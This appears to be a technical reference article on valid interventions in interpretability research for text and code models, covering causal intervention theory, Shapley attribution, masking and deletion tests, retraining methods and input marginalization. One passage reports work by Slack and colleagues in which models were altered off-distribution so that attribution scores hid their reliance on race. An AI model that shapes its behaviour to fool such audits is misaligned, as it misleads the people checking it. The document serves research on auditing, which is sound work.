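# Valid interventions when a model's inputs are text or code

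## What an intervention is, and why text and code make it difficult

Interpretability research studies how machine-learning models turn inputs into outputs, often by experiment. A researcher changes a word in the input or a number inside the network, runs the model again, and compares the new output with the old one. This deliberate change is called an intervention. As in any controlled experiment, if the output changes when only one thing has been changed, that thing caused the difference. With text and code, it is hard to change one thing while keeping everything else the same.

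Before text reaches a language model, a program called the tokenizer splits it into tokens (whole words, pieces of words, punctuation marks and, in code, brackets or stretches of indentation) and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The model is a function that takes a sequence of tokens x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and returns an output y = f(x). In a classifier, y is a score for each label, such as "positive review"; in a model that writes text, it is a probability for each possible next token.

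A model computes its output y from its input x through many layers of arithmetic. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) write this computation as a chain in which a⁽⁰⁾ = x, each later layer computes a⁽ˡ⁾ = f⁽ˡ⁾(a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾) from the one before it, and the last layer gives y. In a language model, each layer holds one vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token position.

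An experimenter can therefore intervene on either the input tokens or the model's internal states. When an input token is changed, the network computes every later activation in the usual way. Changing an internal state means keeping the input and overwriting an activation partway through the computation. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) gives a small numerical example. On the input [0, 1], two hidden units take the values −0.34 and 0.94, and the output is −1.2, which counts as "false" because it is below zero. If the experimenter keeps the input and sets the first unit to 1.34, the output becomes 0.48, which counts as "true". The procedure does not guarantee that some input would produce 1.34 and 0.94 together.

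*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) classifies changes to a model's internals using the vocabulary of causal models. Setting a neuron to zero is a hard intervention. Replacing the formula by which a group of units computes its values is a soft one. Activation patching copies in a value from the model's run on another input. The network itself has no randomness in any of these cases, so the same input and intervention always produce the same result, which is rare in experimental science.

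### Setting a value and observing it

The standard notation for interventions is the do-operator, introduced by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Falling air pressure causes both low barometer readings and storms, so P(storm | reading = low) is high. But pushing the needle down by hand does not make a storm more likely, so P(storm | do(reading = low)) is no higher than the probability of a storm on any other day. In a system of equations, the do-operator replaces the equation that normally determines a variable with one that sets it to a constant, and leaves the other equations unchanged.

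The same gap exists with text. Suppose a model rates the urgency of customer emails, and emails containing "please" get lower ratings. The word itself may lower the rating, or customers who write "please" may tend to have smaller problems, with the model's rating depending on the problems. Comparing existing emails cannot distinguish these explanations, but adding or removing the word might, if the change is of the right kind.

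The philosopher James Woodward spelled out in 2003 what the right kind is, in a definition that Baumgartner and Gebharter, in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, quote and take apart. Let I be an intervention on a variable X, made in order to learn X's effect on Y. Then:

1. I causes X to take its value.
2. I overrides whatever else would normally have determined X.
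3. I reaches Y only by way of X.
4. I is statistically independent of any other cause of Y that acts by a route outside X.

*Causation and Manipulability*, Woodward's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses a drug trial to illustrate a breach of condition 3. The drug does nothing, but administering it has a placebo effect, so patients recover anyway. The barometer example can also illustrate a breach of condition 4. If an experimenter checks the air pressure before deciding where to put the needle, the reading will still predict storms, even though the experimenter set the needle freely.

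Philosophers call a manipulation of X fat-handed when it changes other causes of Y along with X. Some fat-handed manipulations result from carelessness, but Baumgartner and Gebharter describe a kind that no amount of care can avoid. A mimosa folds its leaves when touched because potassium ions leave certain cells, the cells lose pressure, and the tissue collapses. Nobody can make the plant fold without changing its cells, since the folding consists in what the cells do. A touch therefore affects the whole and the parts along separate paths, so under Woodward's definition it is not an intervention on the folding with respect to the cells.

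The properties of a text are related to its words in much the same way. An email's politeness consists in its wording, so no edit can change the politeness without changing the wording. Baumgartner and Gebharter report that Woodward later amended his definition for such cases, so that a route through the things that make up X no longer counts as a side route. For text, the amended definition is arguably too permissive. "Please" is among the words that make an email polite, so any effect it has by adding length, or by turning a command into a request, would count as an effect of politeness.

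### What text and code add

In a drug trial, a dose of zero represents the absence of treatment, but text has no equally obvious value for a missing part. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys methods that compute attribution scores, which measure how much each part of an input contributed to the output. It lists what researchers use to stand for a missing part: zeros, the population average, a sample from the training data, a blurred image, or a paraphrase. Zeros and averages make some sense for a person's income, but token numbers are labels, and the average of two of them is the label of some unrelated third token. Researchers can instead average the vectors that the model assigns to tokens, but the result may not match any word. Deleting a word leaves a shorter text with its own meaning ("not bad" becomes "bad"), and masking replaces the word with a placeholder,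 which the model also responds to.

Grammar adds to the difficulty. In "The keys to the cabinet are missing", changing "keys" to "key" makes the verb wrong, and any change in the output may be a response to that mistake. Correcting the verb means changing two tokens instead of one. Code has even stricter rules. Suppose a short function starts with `total = 0`, adds up a list of prices and ends with `return total`. Renaming the variable in the last line alone makes the program crash. Renaming it everywhere preserves what the program does but takes several edits. Changing the 0 to a 1 takes a single edit and leaves the code valid, but the function now computes something else.

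Replacing a word can also change the length of the input. If an experimenter replaces "Rome" with "Reykjavik", the tokenizer may split the new name into several tokens, which shifts every later token. Language models are sensitive to position, so this shift is a second change. It also makes runs harder to compare, because copying an activation from position 7 of one text to position 7 of another is informative only if both positions hold corresponding words.

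The deepest difficulty concerns properties of whole texts. Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, ask what effect a polite or a rude email has on the time it takes to get an answer, using emails that people have already sent. To separate tone from topic, an analyst must compare polite and rude emails that are alike in every other respect that matters. This requires that both sorts occur at each level of the other factors:

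0 < P(polite | other factors) < 1.

Statisticians call this condition overlap. The other factors are somewhere in the text, but nobody has labelled them, so the natural precaution is to hold the entire text constant. Overlap then fails, because two emails with the same words can't differ in politeness. Given the text, the probability that the email is polite is exactly 0 or 1.

Gui and Veitch avoid this problem by dividing the text, in theory, into a part that depends on tone alone, a part that depends on both tone and other factors, and a part that depends on the other factors alone. If the analyst ignores the first part and holds the other two constant, tone can still vary. Because these parts can't be separated in actual text, they train a small language model to predict the outcome twice for each email, once as if it were polite and once as if it were rude, and use the two predictions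 as a summary of what to hold constant. They prove that this summary is enough, provided that readers perceive the tone the writer intended, that the text contains all the common causes of tone and outcome, and that the parts held constant do not themselves reveal the tone. The effect they recover is narrower than "the effect of politeness" because it excludes any effect tone has through wording that the topic also shapes, such as an apology for a particular delay.

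Someone studying a model can write the rude version of an email herself and submit it, which an analyst of old emails cannot do. She must still decide which words belong to the tone and which to the message, and there are many possible rude versions. Dong gives a medical parallel in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*. Total cholesterol is the sum of a harmful component and a protective one, so a trial can bring patients to a "medium" level with quite different mixtures, some worse for the heart than others. "The effect of medium cholesterol" therefore has no definite size, even if every manipulation was perfect. An instruction to make an email ruder is similarly ambiguous. Dropping the greeting and adding an insult both make the email ruder, but there is no reason to expect them to change the output in the same way.

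### Target, isolation and support

Three tests follow from this, and the later cases apply them. The tests are this reference's own grouping of the causal conditions above, with one requirement added.

An edit meets the **target** requirement if it changes the intended thing to the intended value, which covers Woodward's conditions 1 and 2. An edit meant to make an email rude fails if it only makes it curt, and a supposedly superficial edit fails if it alters the substance. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) describes a puzzle in which an object's colour determines its role. Swapping the colours changes the puzzle, so a model that gives the same answer afterwards has not shown desirable robustness to colour.

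**Isolation** means that the edit changed nothing else that matters to the output. This covers conditions 3 and 4, and fat-handed edits fail it. The qualifier "that matters to the output" is needed because editing text nearly always changes something else. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* advises keeping edits local and stating which properties an edit changes and which it preserves.

**Support** means that an intervention produces an input or internal state the model could encounter in training or normal use. Without support, the input or state is off-distribution. Woodward's four conditions don't require support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes "setting" interventions, which can give a variable any value, from interventions that must be possible in some sense. The sense it recommends is lenient, because we need only a coherent theory that lets us work out what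 would happen. By that standard, we can ask how the tides would behave if the moon were twice as far away, since we can calculate the answer from Newton's theory whether or not anything could move the moon.

A researcher can always find out what a neural network would do under an intervention by running it. The tides would obey the same law as they do today if the Moon were twice as far away. A network's outputs on inputs unlike its training data also follow from the same weights as its ordinary outputs, but training did nothing to make them sensible or consistent with the ordinary ones. Whether this matters depends on what the researcher wants to conclude.

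### Two functions that agree on all the data

For example, suppose a model has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. In the data they are always equal, and each value occurs half the time, so the only inputs that occur are (0, 0) and (1, 1). The models f = x₁ and g = x₁ × x₂ both return 0 on (0, 0) and 1 on (1, 1), so no test on real data can distinguish them.

Now ask how much each input contributed to the output at (1, 1). A popular answer uses Shapley values, an attribution score from game theory. Let v(S) be the model's expected output when only the inputs in the set S are known. The score for x₁ is its average contribution over the two orders in which the inputs can become known:

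φ₁ = ½[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1, 2}) − v({2})],

and likewise for x₂. Everything now turns on what happens to an unknown input. The conditional version draws it from the data that are consistent with the known input, so if x₁ is 1, x₂ is 1 as well. The marginal version draws it from its overall distribution and disregards the known input, so x₂ is 0 half the time whatever x₁ may be.

| Known inputs, each set to 1 | Conditional, f and g | Marginal, f | Marginal, g |
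|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| x₂ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Score of x₁** | **0.25** | **0.5** | **0.25** |
| **Score of x₂** | **0.25** | **0** | **0.25** |

Conditional scores are the same for f and g, and they give x₂ half the credit in f even though f ignores x₂. Marginal scores differ between the two models and give x₂ no credit in f, which seems right. But computing them requires evaluating the models at (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur. The marginal scores differ only because f returns 1 at (1, 0) and g returns 0.

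Supporters of marginal scores argue that they correspond to what an experimenter does. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) sets out the argument as Janzing and colleagues made it in 2020. The argument distinguishes a feature of the world, such as an applicant's real income, from the number typed into the model. Real income has causes and effects among the other features, but the typed numbers do not affect one another. Setting one of them therefore leaves the others at their usual distribution, and do(x₁ = 1) gives exactly the marginal calculation. On this view, conditioning confuses observing a value with setting it, which is the same mistake as in the barometer example.

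The objection to using impossible inputs is that the model's behaviour on them may be arbitrary, and someone can exploit this. Taufiq and colleagues cite 2020 work by Slack and colleagues, who took models that relied entirely on a sensitive attribute, such as race, and altered them only on inputs outside the data. The altered models discriminated as before, but the marginal scores attributed none of their output to the attribute. The same trick works in the toy case. Let a third model k return x₁ when the two inputs are equal and x₂ when they differ. On every real input, k copies its output from x₁. Yet its marginal scores are 0 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂, because k's output equals x₂ on all four combinations of inputs. An unsupported query that correctly separated f from g is therefore misleading about how k gets its answers in practice.

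Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argued that the choice between marginal and conditional scores depends on the purpose. They trained a simple model to predict loan defaults and asked which scores would best help a rejected applicant. For each applicant, they reset up to ten features to their averages, one at a time in order of score, and tracked the predicted risk. Following the marginal scores, which are true to the model, lowered the risk much faster, because conditional scores give credit to features the model does not use, and changing those does not affect its prediction. In a second experiment, they took real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them, and fitted a model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. The conditional scores recovered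 more of the 40 genes, because they spread credit to genes the model had dropped. A biologist looking for those genes therefore needs the conditional scores, which are true to the data.

That settlement is sensible, but a researcher who studies a language model has two aims that can conflict. She wants to be true to the model, which favours marginal scores, and she also wants to know how the model behaves on ordinary text. Sarpong and Commey note that the two calculations agree only when the features are independent, and neighbouring words rarely are.

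Taufiq and colleagues propose a compromise called ManifoldShap. It sets the known inputs by intervention, as the marginal method does, but discards every combination outside the region where real data lie. Altering a model outside that region therefore no longer changes the scores. When features are only loosely correlated, the method can still distinguish an input the model uses from one that is only correlated with it. It cannot do so in the toy case, where setting x₁ to 1 permits only the combination (1, 1), and the scores are 0.25 and 0.25 for each of f, g and k. No refinement could separate the three functions, because they are identical on the permitted inputs. When two features always vary together in the data, a researcher can either stay within the data and give up on telling them apart, or leave the data and accept that the model's behaviour there may be irrelevant.

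So whether an intervention is valid depends on the claim. "The output of f would stay the same if somebody fed it (1, 0)" is a claim about an input that never occurs, and an unsupported query is the right way to test it. "The output on ordinary inputs is 1 when both features are 1" needs no unsupported query. Mechanism claims, which are about how a model computes its output on ordinary inputs, are the difficult ones. f, g and k compute their outputs differently on these inputs, but input–output tests on the data cannot show this, so one has to examine their internal computations.

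### Which evidence licenses which claim

Joshi and colleagues argue that interpretability papers, which study models' internals, often claim more than their experiments support. They compare the claims with the evidence using Pearl's ladder, whose three rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one rung is not enough to support a claim on a higher one. Their running example is a chatbot's refusal to answer harmful requests.

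Suppose a researcher can predict from the activations at some layer whether the model will refuse. This is association. It shows that information about refusal is available at that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal, since an earlier layer might influence both the activations and the refusal. Suppose she then overwrites the activations and the refusal rate changes. This is an intervention, and it shows that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions she tested. It doesn't show that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will be the same on a new jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around the model's refusals. The counterfactual rung concerns whether the same change to the activations would have made the model refuse on a particular prompt where it complied, and the answer applies only to that run.

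Joshi and colleagues describe a common gap between showing that "changing this changes the output" and concluding that "this is how the model does it". An activation-patching experiment can show that a set of components is sufficient to shift the output on average. But other components might have worked as well, in which case the set is neither necessary nor unique. They hold that necessity belongs on the counterfactual rung of the causal ladder, and that counterfactual claims remain largely unverifiable without further supervision.

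Neural networks seem to avoid that last problem. A doctor cannot both treat a patient and leave her untreated at the same time, but a researcher can run the same prompt through the same network twice, once with a component intact and once with it overwritten. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* states that both results are deterministic. The researcher can therefore compute the counterfactual for one prompt and one replacement value. But the network's components, like its inputs, lack a neutral value, so a second run cannot settle which replacement amounts to "without this component". Zero, an average and a value from another prompt may all give different answers.

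A place on the ladder also doesn't guarantee that an input is within the data's support. Feeding (1, 0) to the function f gives perfectly good interventional evidence about an input that never occurs. Joshi and colleagues treat this separately as a question of transportability, which concerns the conditions under which an effect found in one setting holds in another.

They also ran a pilot study to estimate how common the overstatement is. For each of 186 claims from 50 papers, they noted the rung of the method and the rung that the wording suggested. Roughly half the claims could be read as stronger than the method supported. They inferred the wording's rung from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers use without causal intent, and they attribute the mismatch more to the field's unsettled vocabulary than to its findings. The figure is therefore better evidence of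 how researchers in the field write than of how often they are wrong.

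## Deleting and masking words in a text classifier

The obvious way to test whether a text classifier relied on a particular word is to remove the word and measure how far the classifier's confidence drops. Many attribution scores are computed this way, and researchers also use the procedure to evaluate attribution scores. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) examined both uses. Its classifiers were built from BERT and RoBERTa, language models from 2018 and 2019 that learned by guessing hidden words in ordinary text. Engineers turn such a model into a classifier by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on labelled examples. Both models are now small and old, but the same question arises with newer ones: what to put in place of the removed word.

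### Sufficiency and Comprehensiveness

Here an explanation is a selection of the words that supposedly mattered most. DeYoung and colleagues proposed two scores for it in 2020. Let f(x) be the probability that the classifier gives to the label it predicts for the full text x. Then:

Sufficiency = f(x) − f(x with only the selected words kept)

Comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x with the selected words removed)

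Suppose a classifier rates "a slow but deeply moving film" as positive with probability 0.92, and an explanation selects "deeply moving". If those two words alone give 0.88, Sufficiency is the drop of 0.04. If the other four words alone give 0.30, Comprehensiveness is the drop of 0.62. A good explanation has low Sufficiency, because the selected words alone give nearly the same probability, and high Comprehensiveness, because removing them lowers the probability sharply. Hase and colleagues average each score over several sizes of selection, from 5% to 50% of the text. Both scores are still used, for example in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), which applies them to token attributions on six language models.

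### Five ways to take a word out

Neither score has a definite value until somebody decides how to remove a word. Hase and colleagues compared five methods.

| Method | What happens when "deeply moving" goes |
|---|---|
| Cutting out | The classifier receives "a slow but film", and the last word moves forward |
| [MASK] token | The classifier receives "a slow but [MASK] [MASK] film" |
| Zero embedding | Both positions remain, but the vectors that represent their words contain only zeros |
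| Attention mask | Both positions remain, but no other position can draw information from them |
| Averaging over replacements | A language model fills the gap with likely words several times, and the researcher averages the classifier's predictions |

To estimate how far off-distribution the methods leave the input, they used each one to remove the same share of randomly chosen words (20%, 50% or 80%) and measured the classifiers' accuracy. Some of the fall in accuracy comes from lost information, but that loss should be about equal for all five methods, so they attributed any difference between methods to how far off-distribution the altered inputs are. They ran the test on two datasets, with ten random seeds per model. The task in SNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. SST-2 consists of sentences from film reviews.

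The attention mask and the [MASK] token did best. The better of the two beat the third-placed method by a maximum of 1.6 to 5.5 accuracy points, depending on the model and dataset. Zero embeddings fell as much as 10.45 points behind [MASK] for BERT on SST-2, and averaging over replacements was regularly more than 10 points behind the best method. The original training of BERT and RoBERTa helps explain the success of [MASK], since it used that token constantly, though not for classification.

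The poor result for averaging should be treated with more caution. Hase and colleagues took a majority vote over ten random selections of removed words for the four faster methods, but used only one selection for averaging because it was so slow. This put averaging at a disadvantage. Accuracy is also a doubtful measure of how strange this method's inputs are. A language model that fills the gap in "a slow but … film" may well write "dull", which makes an ordinary sentence with a different label. The classifier then loses accuracy because the meaning changed (a failure of isolation), even though the input has full support. Deleting words can also change the meaning.

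### The lost word and the strange input

A common complaint about removal tests is that the resulting drop in accuracy has no clear meaning. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) supported this complaint with an image experiment in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They overwrote a random 90% of each image with a constant colour, and a trained classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New classifiers trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information had therefore survived, and the first classifier had failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

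Hase and colleagues reject this objection when the goal is to explain one trained model. They see the cause as unambiguous because the researcher replaced some features and that changed the model's prediction. A classifier that handles the altered text well is a different model, trained on different data, so its accuracy doesn't explain why the original model's confidence fell.

When a word is masked, the drop in the classifier's confidence reflects the whole replacement, including the classifier's response to the placeholder. A researcher who concludes from the drop that the classifier relied on "moving" is attributing all of it to the missing word. She can test this without training a second model by masking "a" and "film" instead. If that lowers confidence as much as masking "deeply moving", the placeholder causes much of the drop.

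Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) ran a control of this kind on images in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. Blacking out patches quickly changed the predictions of a convolutional network, an older type of image classifier, even when they started with the least relevant patches. The network classified a photograph of a flatworm with missing patches as "crossword puzzle", a label that fits the black squares. They named this effect missingness bias. A vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches, showed little of this bias when they dropped the patches altogether. The nearest equivalent for text is the attention mask, since the remaining words keep their positions.

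### The argument from seed and prior

Hase and colleagues object to off-distribution inputs for a different reason. They argue that when people are told a word was important, they expect to learn how the training data led the model to treat that word as evidence. If other things shape the explanation, it conveys something different from what its readers think. Jacovi and Goldberg had earlier called this fault social misalignment.

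Training data does not determine a model's answer to an unfamiliar input, so the answer also depends on the random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples, and on the model's prior, meaning the tendencies built in by its designers' choices of architecture and training settings. Attribution scores, Sufficiency and Comprehensiveness therefore partly reflect the seed and the prior when they are computed from such answers.

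One example is a BERT classifier trained on a sentiment dictionary, where every input is a single word. Masking that word always leaves a lone [MASK], so every attribution score is f(word) − f([MASK]). No training example constrained the value of f([MASK]).

Suppose two copies of the classifier, trained from different seeds, give identical outputs for every word in the dictionary. Both classify "excellent" as positive and "dreadful" as negative, each with probability 0.98. However, the first copy happens to rate [MASK] positive with probability 0.5, and the second with probability 0.9. In the first copy, both words get a score of 0.48. In the second, "excellent" gets 0.08 and "dreadful" gets 0.88, so that copy appears to rely mostly on negative words, even though the two behave identically on every word they will ever be given.

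The reasoning is sound, but it starts from an assumption about what readers want, which Hase and colleagues do not support with a survey. Someone debugging a particular network may want the explanation to reflect accidents of its training, including the effects of the random seed. The experiments measure accuracy and explanation scores, but not how much the explanation of a given sentence varies from seed to seed, so the size of the problem in full-length text remains unknown.

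### Confident answers to nonsense

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, showed that a model's confidence can be misleading on shortened text. Their method, input reduction, repeatedly deletes the word that matters least to the prediction and stops before the prediction changes. One of their models answered questions about a paragraph. When asked "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", it gave the correct answer with confidence 0.78. After input reduction shortened the question to "did", the model gave the same answer with confidence 0.91.

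The Sufficiency of "did" is therefore 0.78 − 0.91 = −0.13, better than a perfect explanation could be expected to score. People could make little of such remnants. Crowd workers scored 80.58 on the original questions and 31.72 on the reduced ones, and when they compared a reduced question with one shortened at random they had almost no preference. Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence, since nothing in training had rewarded the models for being unsure about nonsense. (The same method has been turned on programs, where a shortened input raises further problems.)

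In another example, the question was where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl. "Broncos" was the first word deleted, and the model's confidence stayed near 0.9. Feng and colleagues consider this a fault in the model, because the question has no answer without the team's name. But the paragraph was still complete, and the model may have relied on it when the name was missing. Since the paragraph also gives the Panthers' practice location, a better-supported test is to replace "Broncos" with "Panthers" and check whether the answer changes. If it does, the model uses the name in ordinary questions, and the deletion wrongly suggested that it doesn't.

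### Training on masked inputs

Hase and colleagues propose making masked text familiar to the classifier by training on it. Their method, Counterfactual Training, includes each example in a batch twice, once whole and once with 50% to 95% of its words removed at random, with the same label both times. BERT classifiers trained this way on SNLI were up to 22.9 points more accurate on inputs with missing words, and the differences between removal methods almost disappeared.

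Ordinary accuracy fell by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets. The changes ranged from a loss of 1.46 points on a set of medical-trial questions to a gain of 0.06 on a fact-checking set, and most were smaller than the margins of error on the individual figures. Training also takes more computation, because each batch is twice as large.

Explanations scored worse after classifiers were trained on masked text, which is some of the best evidence for the original complaint. On SNLI, Hase and colleagues searched random selections of words for the one with the lowest Sufficiency. The lowest score averaged 15.38 points for these classifiers, compared with −1.54 for standard ones, where a fraction of the words produced more confidence than the full text. Comprehensiveness fell on every dataset, by up to 24 points. The earlier scores were good in part because it is easy to push a model to extreme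 confidence with kinds of input it was never trained on.

If "deeply moving" is hidden, it is unclear whether "a slow but … film" should still be labeled positive. Hase and colleagues argue that a well-trained model will treat the gap as missing evidence and give each label the probability that the visible words warrant. Feng and colleagues instead fine-tuned their models to be as uncertain as possible on reduced inputs, which lengthened the average reduced question from 2.27 words to 4.97 with no loss of accuracy. Both procedures give the model a settled response to incomplete text, but the responses differ, and the data alone did not determine which to use.

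The first choice can also change which words the classifier uses. A model that predicts labels from whatever words are visible computes the conditional version of the attribution calculation, which gave x₂ half the credit in a function that ignored x₂. Suppose "masterpiece" and "superb" always occur together in a set of reviews, and a standard classifier uses only "superb". Masked training hides "superb" in many examples, which rewards the classifier for using "masterpiece" instead. Masking tests will then show that "masterpiece" matters, but they can't show whether the classifier uses it when both words are present.

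### Retraining after each removal

Hooker and colleagues train new models only to grade attribution methods. Their procedure, ROAR (for "remove and retrain"), overwrites the pixels that a method ranks highest in every training and test image, then trains a fresh network on the altered images. They do this five times per setting to average out chance variation. If accuracy falls steeply, the overwritten pixels carried information about the label. Several popular attribution methods did no better on this test than a random ranking.

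They acknowledge that the network they test is not the one that produced the attributions, but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, prove that this inference can fail. Their counterexample has two features, of which only the first predicts the label, and a poor model that relies on the second. An accurate attribution selects the second feature, but after that feature is removed, the retrained model still predicts the label from the first, so the attribution gets a bad score. An attribution that always selects the first feature, regardless of the model, gets a perfect score.

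Their experiments showed the same weakness. Erasing half of each bird photograph as a single random rectangle cut accuracy after retraining to 28%, compared with 71% for scattered random pixels, though neither choice depends on a model. Blurring the attribution maps, which can't add information about the model, improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) suggests reading ROAR together with a second test that removes the lowest-ranked features first. This may catch some bad rankings, but both tests still measure what a new model can learn from the remaining data.

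### Correcting the outputs of a frozen model

Retraining is expensive, and outsiders can't retrain a commercial model. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, leave the model alone and adjust its output scores. Their method, MCal, takes the vector z of scores for the possible answers and replaces it with

R(z) = Wz + b,

where they fit the matrix W and the vector b so that the corrected prediction on a masked input matches the model's own prediction on the complete one. With four possible answers, that means fitting 20 numbers. The best results come from a separate correction for each share of missing words.

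One measure of missingness bias is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between how often the model picks each answer on masked inputs and on complete ones. It is zero when the frequencies agree. A model that picked four answers equally often on complete questions, but picked one of them half the time on masked questions and the other three equally often, would score about 0.14.

They tested Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from 2024, on two sets of medical exam questions, replacing words with the string "UNKWORDS".

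| Treatment | MedQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.161 | 0.189 |
| Cutting words out | 0.150 | 0.259 |
| Attention mask | 0.027 | 0.140 |
| Fine-tuning on masked text | 0.170 | 0.152 |
| MCal | 0.0009 | 0.009 |

Fine-tuning did surprisingly little here, given how well it worked for BERT. Sridhar and colleagues suspect that much of MCal's lead comes from using a separate correction for each share of missing words, since a single correction for all shares typically did worse than retraining.

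The measure is also easy to satisfy because it counts how often each answer occurs and ignores which question got it. A model that swapped all its A's and B's on masked questions would still score zero if it had used both equally often. There is also little evidence from text that the correction improves explanations. Sridhar and colleagues report improved Sufficiency on brain scans, but improved Sufficiency is weak support because they fitted the correction to preserve predictions when features are missing. For text, they show an example with GPT-4o-mini in which "hematuria", a symptom relevant to the answer, gained importance after the correction, and they say that medical experts would need to check it.

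### Which model the explanation describes

A company that trains its classifier on masked text before deploying it can use masking to explain the model its customers use. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful only if its scores predict the effects of interventions and the model's training covered those interventions. An auditor who retrains a copy of a finished classifier on masked text gets explanations of the copy, not the original. The copy may reach the same accuracy using different words, and its explanations would not reveal the difference.

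MCal only partly avoids this problem. It leaves the network's internal computation unchanged, but when the correction depends on the share of missing words, a complete sentence and its masked version are corrected differently. Some of the difference between the two outputs may then come from the change in correction, which is again a failure of isolation.

The auditor can at least apply several removal methods to the original classifier and compare the results, which often disagree. *ICE* (2026) found that on Hindi text, switching from deleting words to infilling them raised the faithfulness score of GPT-2's attributions only slightly, from 65.4% to 68.8%, but lowered Llama 3.1's to 35.1%, a level the paper calls anti-faithful. If a word looks important under one removal method and unimportant under another, the auditor has learned something about how the classifier responds to gaps but does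 not yet know whether the classifier relied on the word.

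## Replacing a word with a language model's guesses

In *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) computed attribution scores by averaging over replacements, weighting each word by its likelihood under BERT. They called the method input marginalization.

### Averaging over the likely words

To score the word at position i, the researcher hides it and has BERT assign a probability q(w) to every word w in its vocabulary. She then inserts each candidate in turn, runs the classifier on the completed sentence, and computes the weighted average

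m = Σ q(w) × f(x with w at position i).

The attribution score is the difference between the original output and this average, in log-odds:

score = log₂[f(x) / (1 − f(x))] − log₂[m / (1 − m)].

Log-odds stretch the scale near 0 and 1, so a fall from 0.99 to 0.98 counts for about as much as a fall from 0.67 to 0.50. BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 entries, so the full average is slow to compute. Kim and colleagues skipped candidates with a probability below 0.00001, which left 791 per position on average and hardly changed the scores.

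They expected the method to fix the problem with masking because the classifier only receives sentences that someone might have written. In one example, a classifier rates "It's also, clearly, great fun" as positive with probability 0.979. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowers this to 0.890, so the comma seems to matter. Replacing the comma with "a" gives 0.977, and replacing it with "not" gives 0.457. But BERT gives "not" a probability of only 0.002, so it barely affects the weighted average.

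*Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke and Alt, 2020) independently proposed nearly the same method, using differences in probability instead of log-odds. Harbecke and Alt imagine a classifier that treats broken grammar as a sign of a negative review. Deleting almost any word from "It's a masterpiece" then lowers the positive rating, so every word looks important. Deleting words from a negative review doesn't change its rating, so none of them look important. Replacing a word with a language model's guess, such as "classic" or "failure", keeps the grammar intact and avoids both errors.

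The first results favored input marginalization over replacing words with padding. Kim and colleagues used the word-level sentiment labels in SST-2 to pick out neutral words, which should matter little. These words had an average score of 0.053 with input marginalization and 0.175 with padding.

### Words that their neighbours predict

In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) pointed out that the formula is flawed because BERT's candidates include the original word, which is often the most likely one. For example, when "stepping" is missing from "a good stepping stone for director Sprecher", a phrase in an SST-2 film review, BERT gives it a probability of 0.9793, compared with 0.0050 for "rolling" and 0.0021 for "casting".

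Suppose the classifier's output is 0.95 with "stepping" and 0.40 with any other word in that position. Then

m = 0.9793 × 0.95 + 0.0207 × 0.40 ≈ 0.939,

and the drop is only about 0.011. If the original word were truly gone, the drop would be 0.55. In general, if p is BERT's probability for the original word and f̄ is the average output over the other candidates,

f(x) − m = (1 − p)(f(x) − f̄).

The factor 1 − p comes from BERT alone. For "stepping" it is 0.0207, so no classifier can produce a larger drop.

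Words that a language model can guess from context are common. Pham and colleagues found that BERT's best guess was the original word for 49% of tokens in SST, 59% in e-SNLI (a version of SNLI in which people highlighted the words that justify each label) and 65% in MultiRC, a set of questions about longer passages. BERT assigned these correct guesses an average probability between 0.81 and 0.86. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* similarly reports that, across eight language models, the tokens it scores near zero are mostly ones that the context makes predictable.

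Pham and colleagues also replaced the weights in the classifier's last layer with random ones, which should change any explanation of its decisions. They did this three times, and the scores of "stepping" and "stone" stayed near zero. But on SST-2 as a whole, 62% of the scores computed by input marginalization changed sign, compared with 71% of those computed by deletion. Input marginalization is therefore less sensitive to the classifier than deletion is, but still quite sensitive.

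The limit of 1 − p also applies only to differences in probability. In log-odds, the "stepping" example has a score of 0.31, while true removal would give 4.83. If the classifier's original output were 0.9996 instead of 0.95, the score would be about 5.0, compared with 11.9 for true removal. A predictable word can therefore get a sizeable score when the classifier is very confident, but that score is still less than half of what true removal would give.

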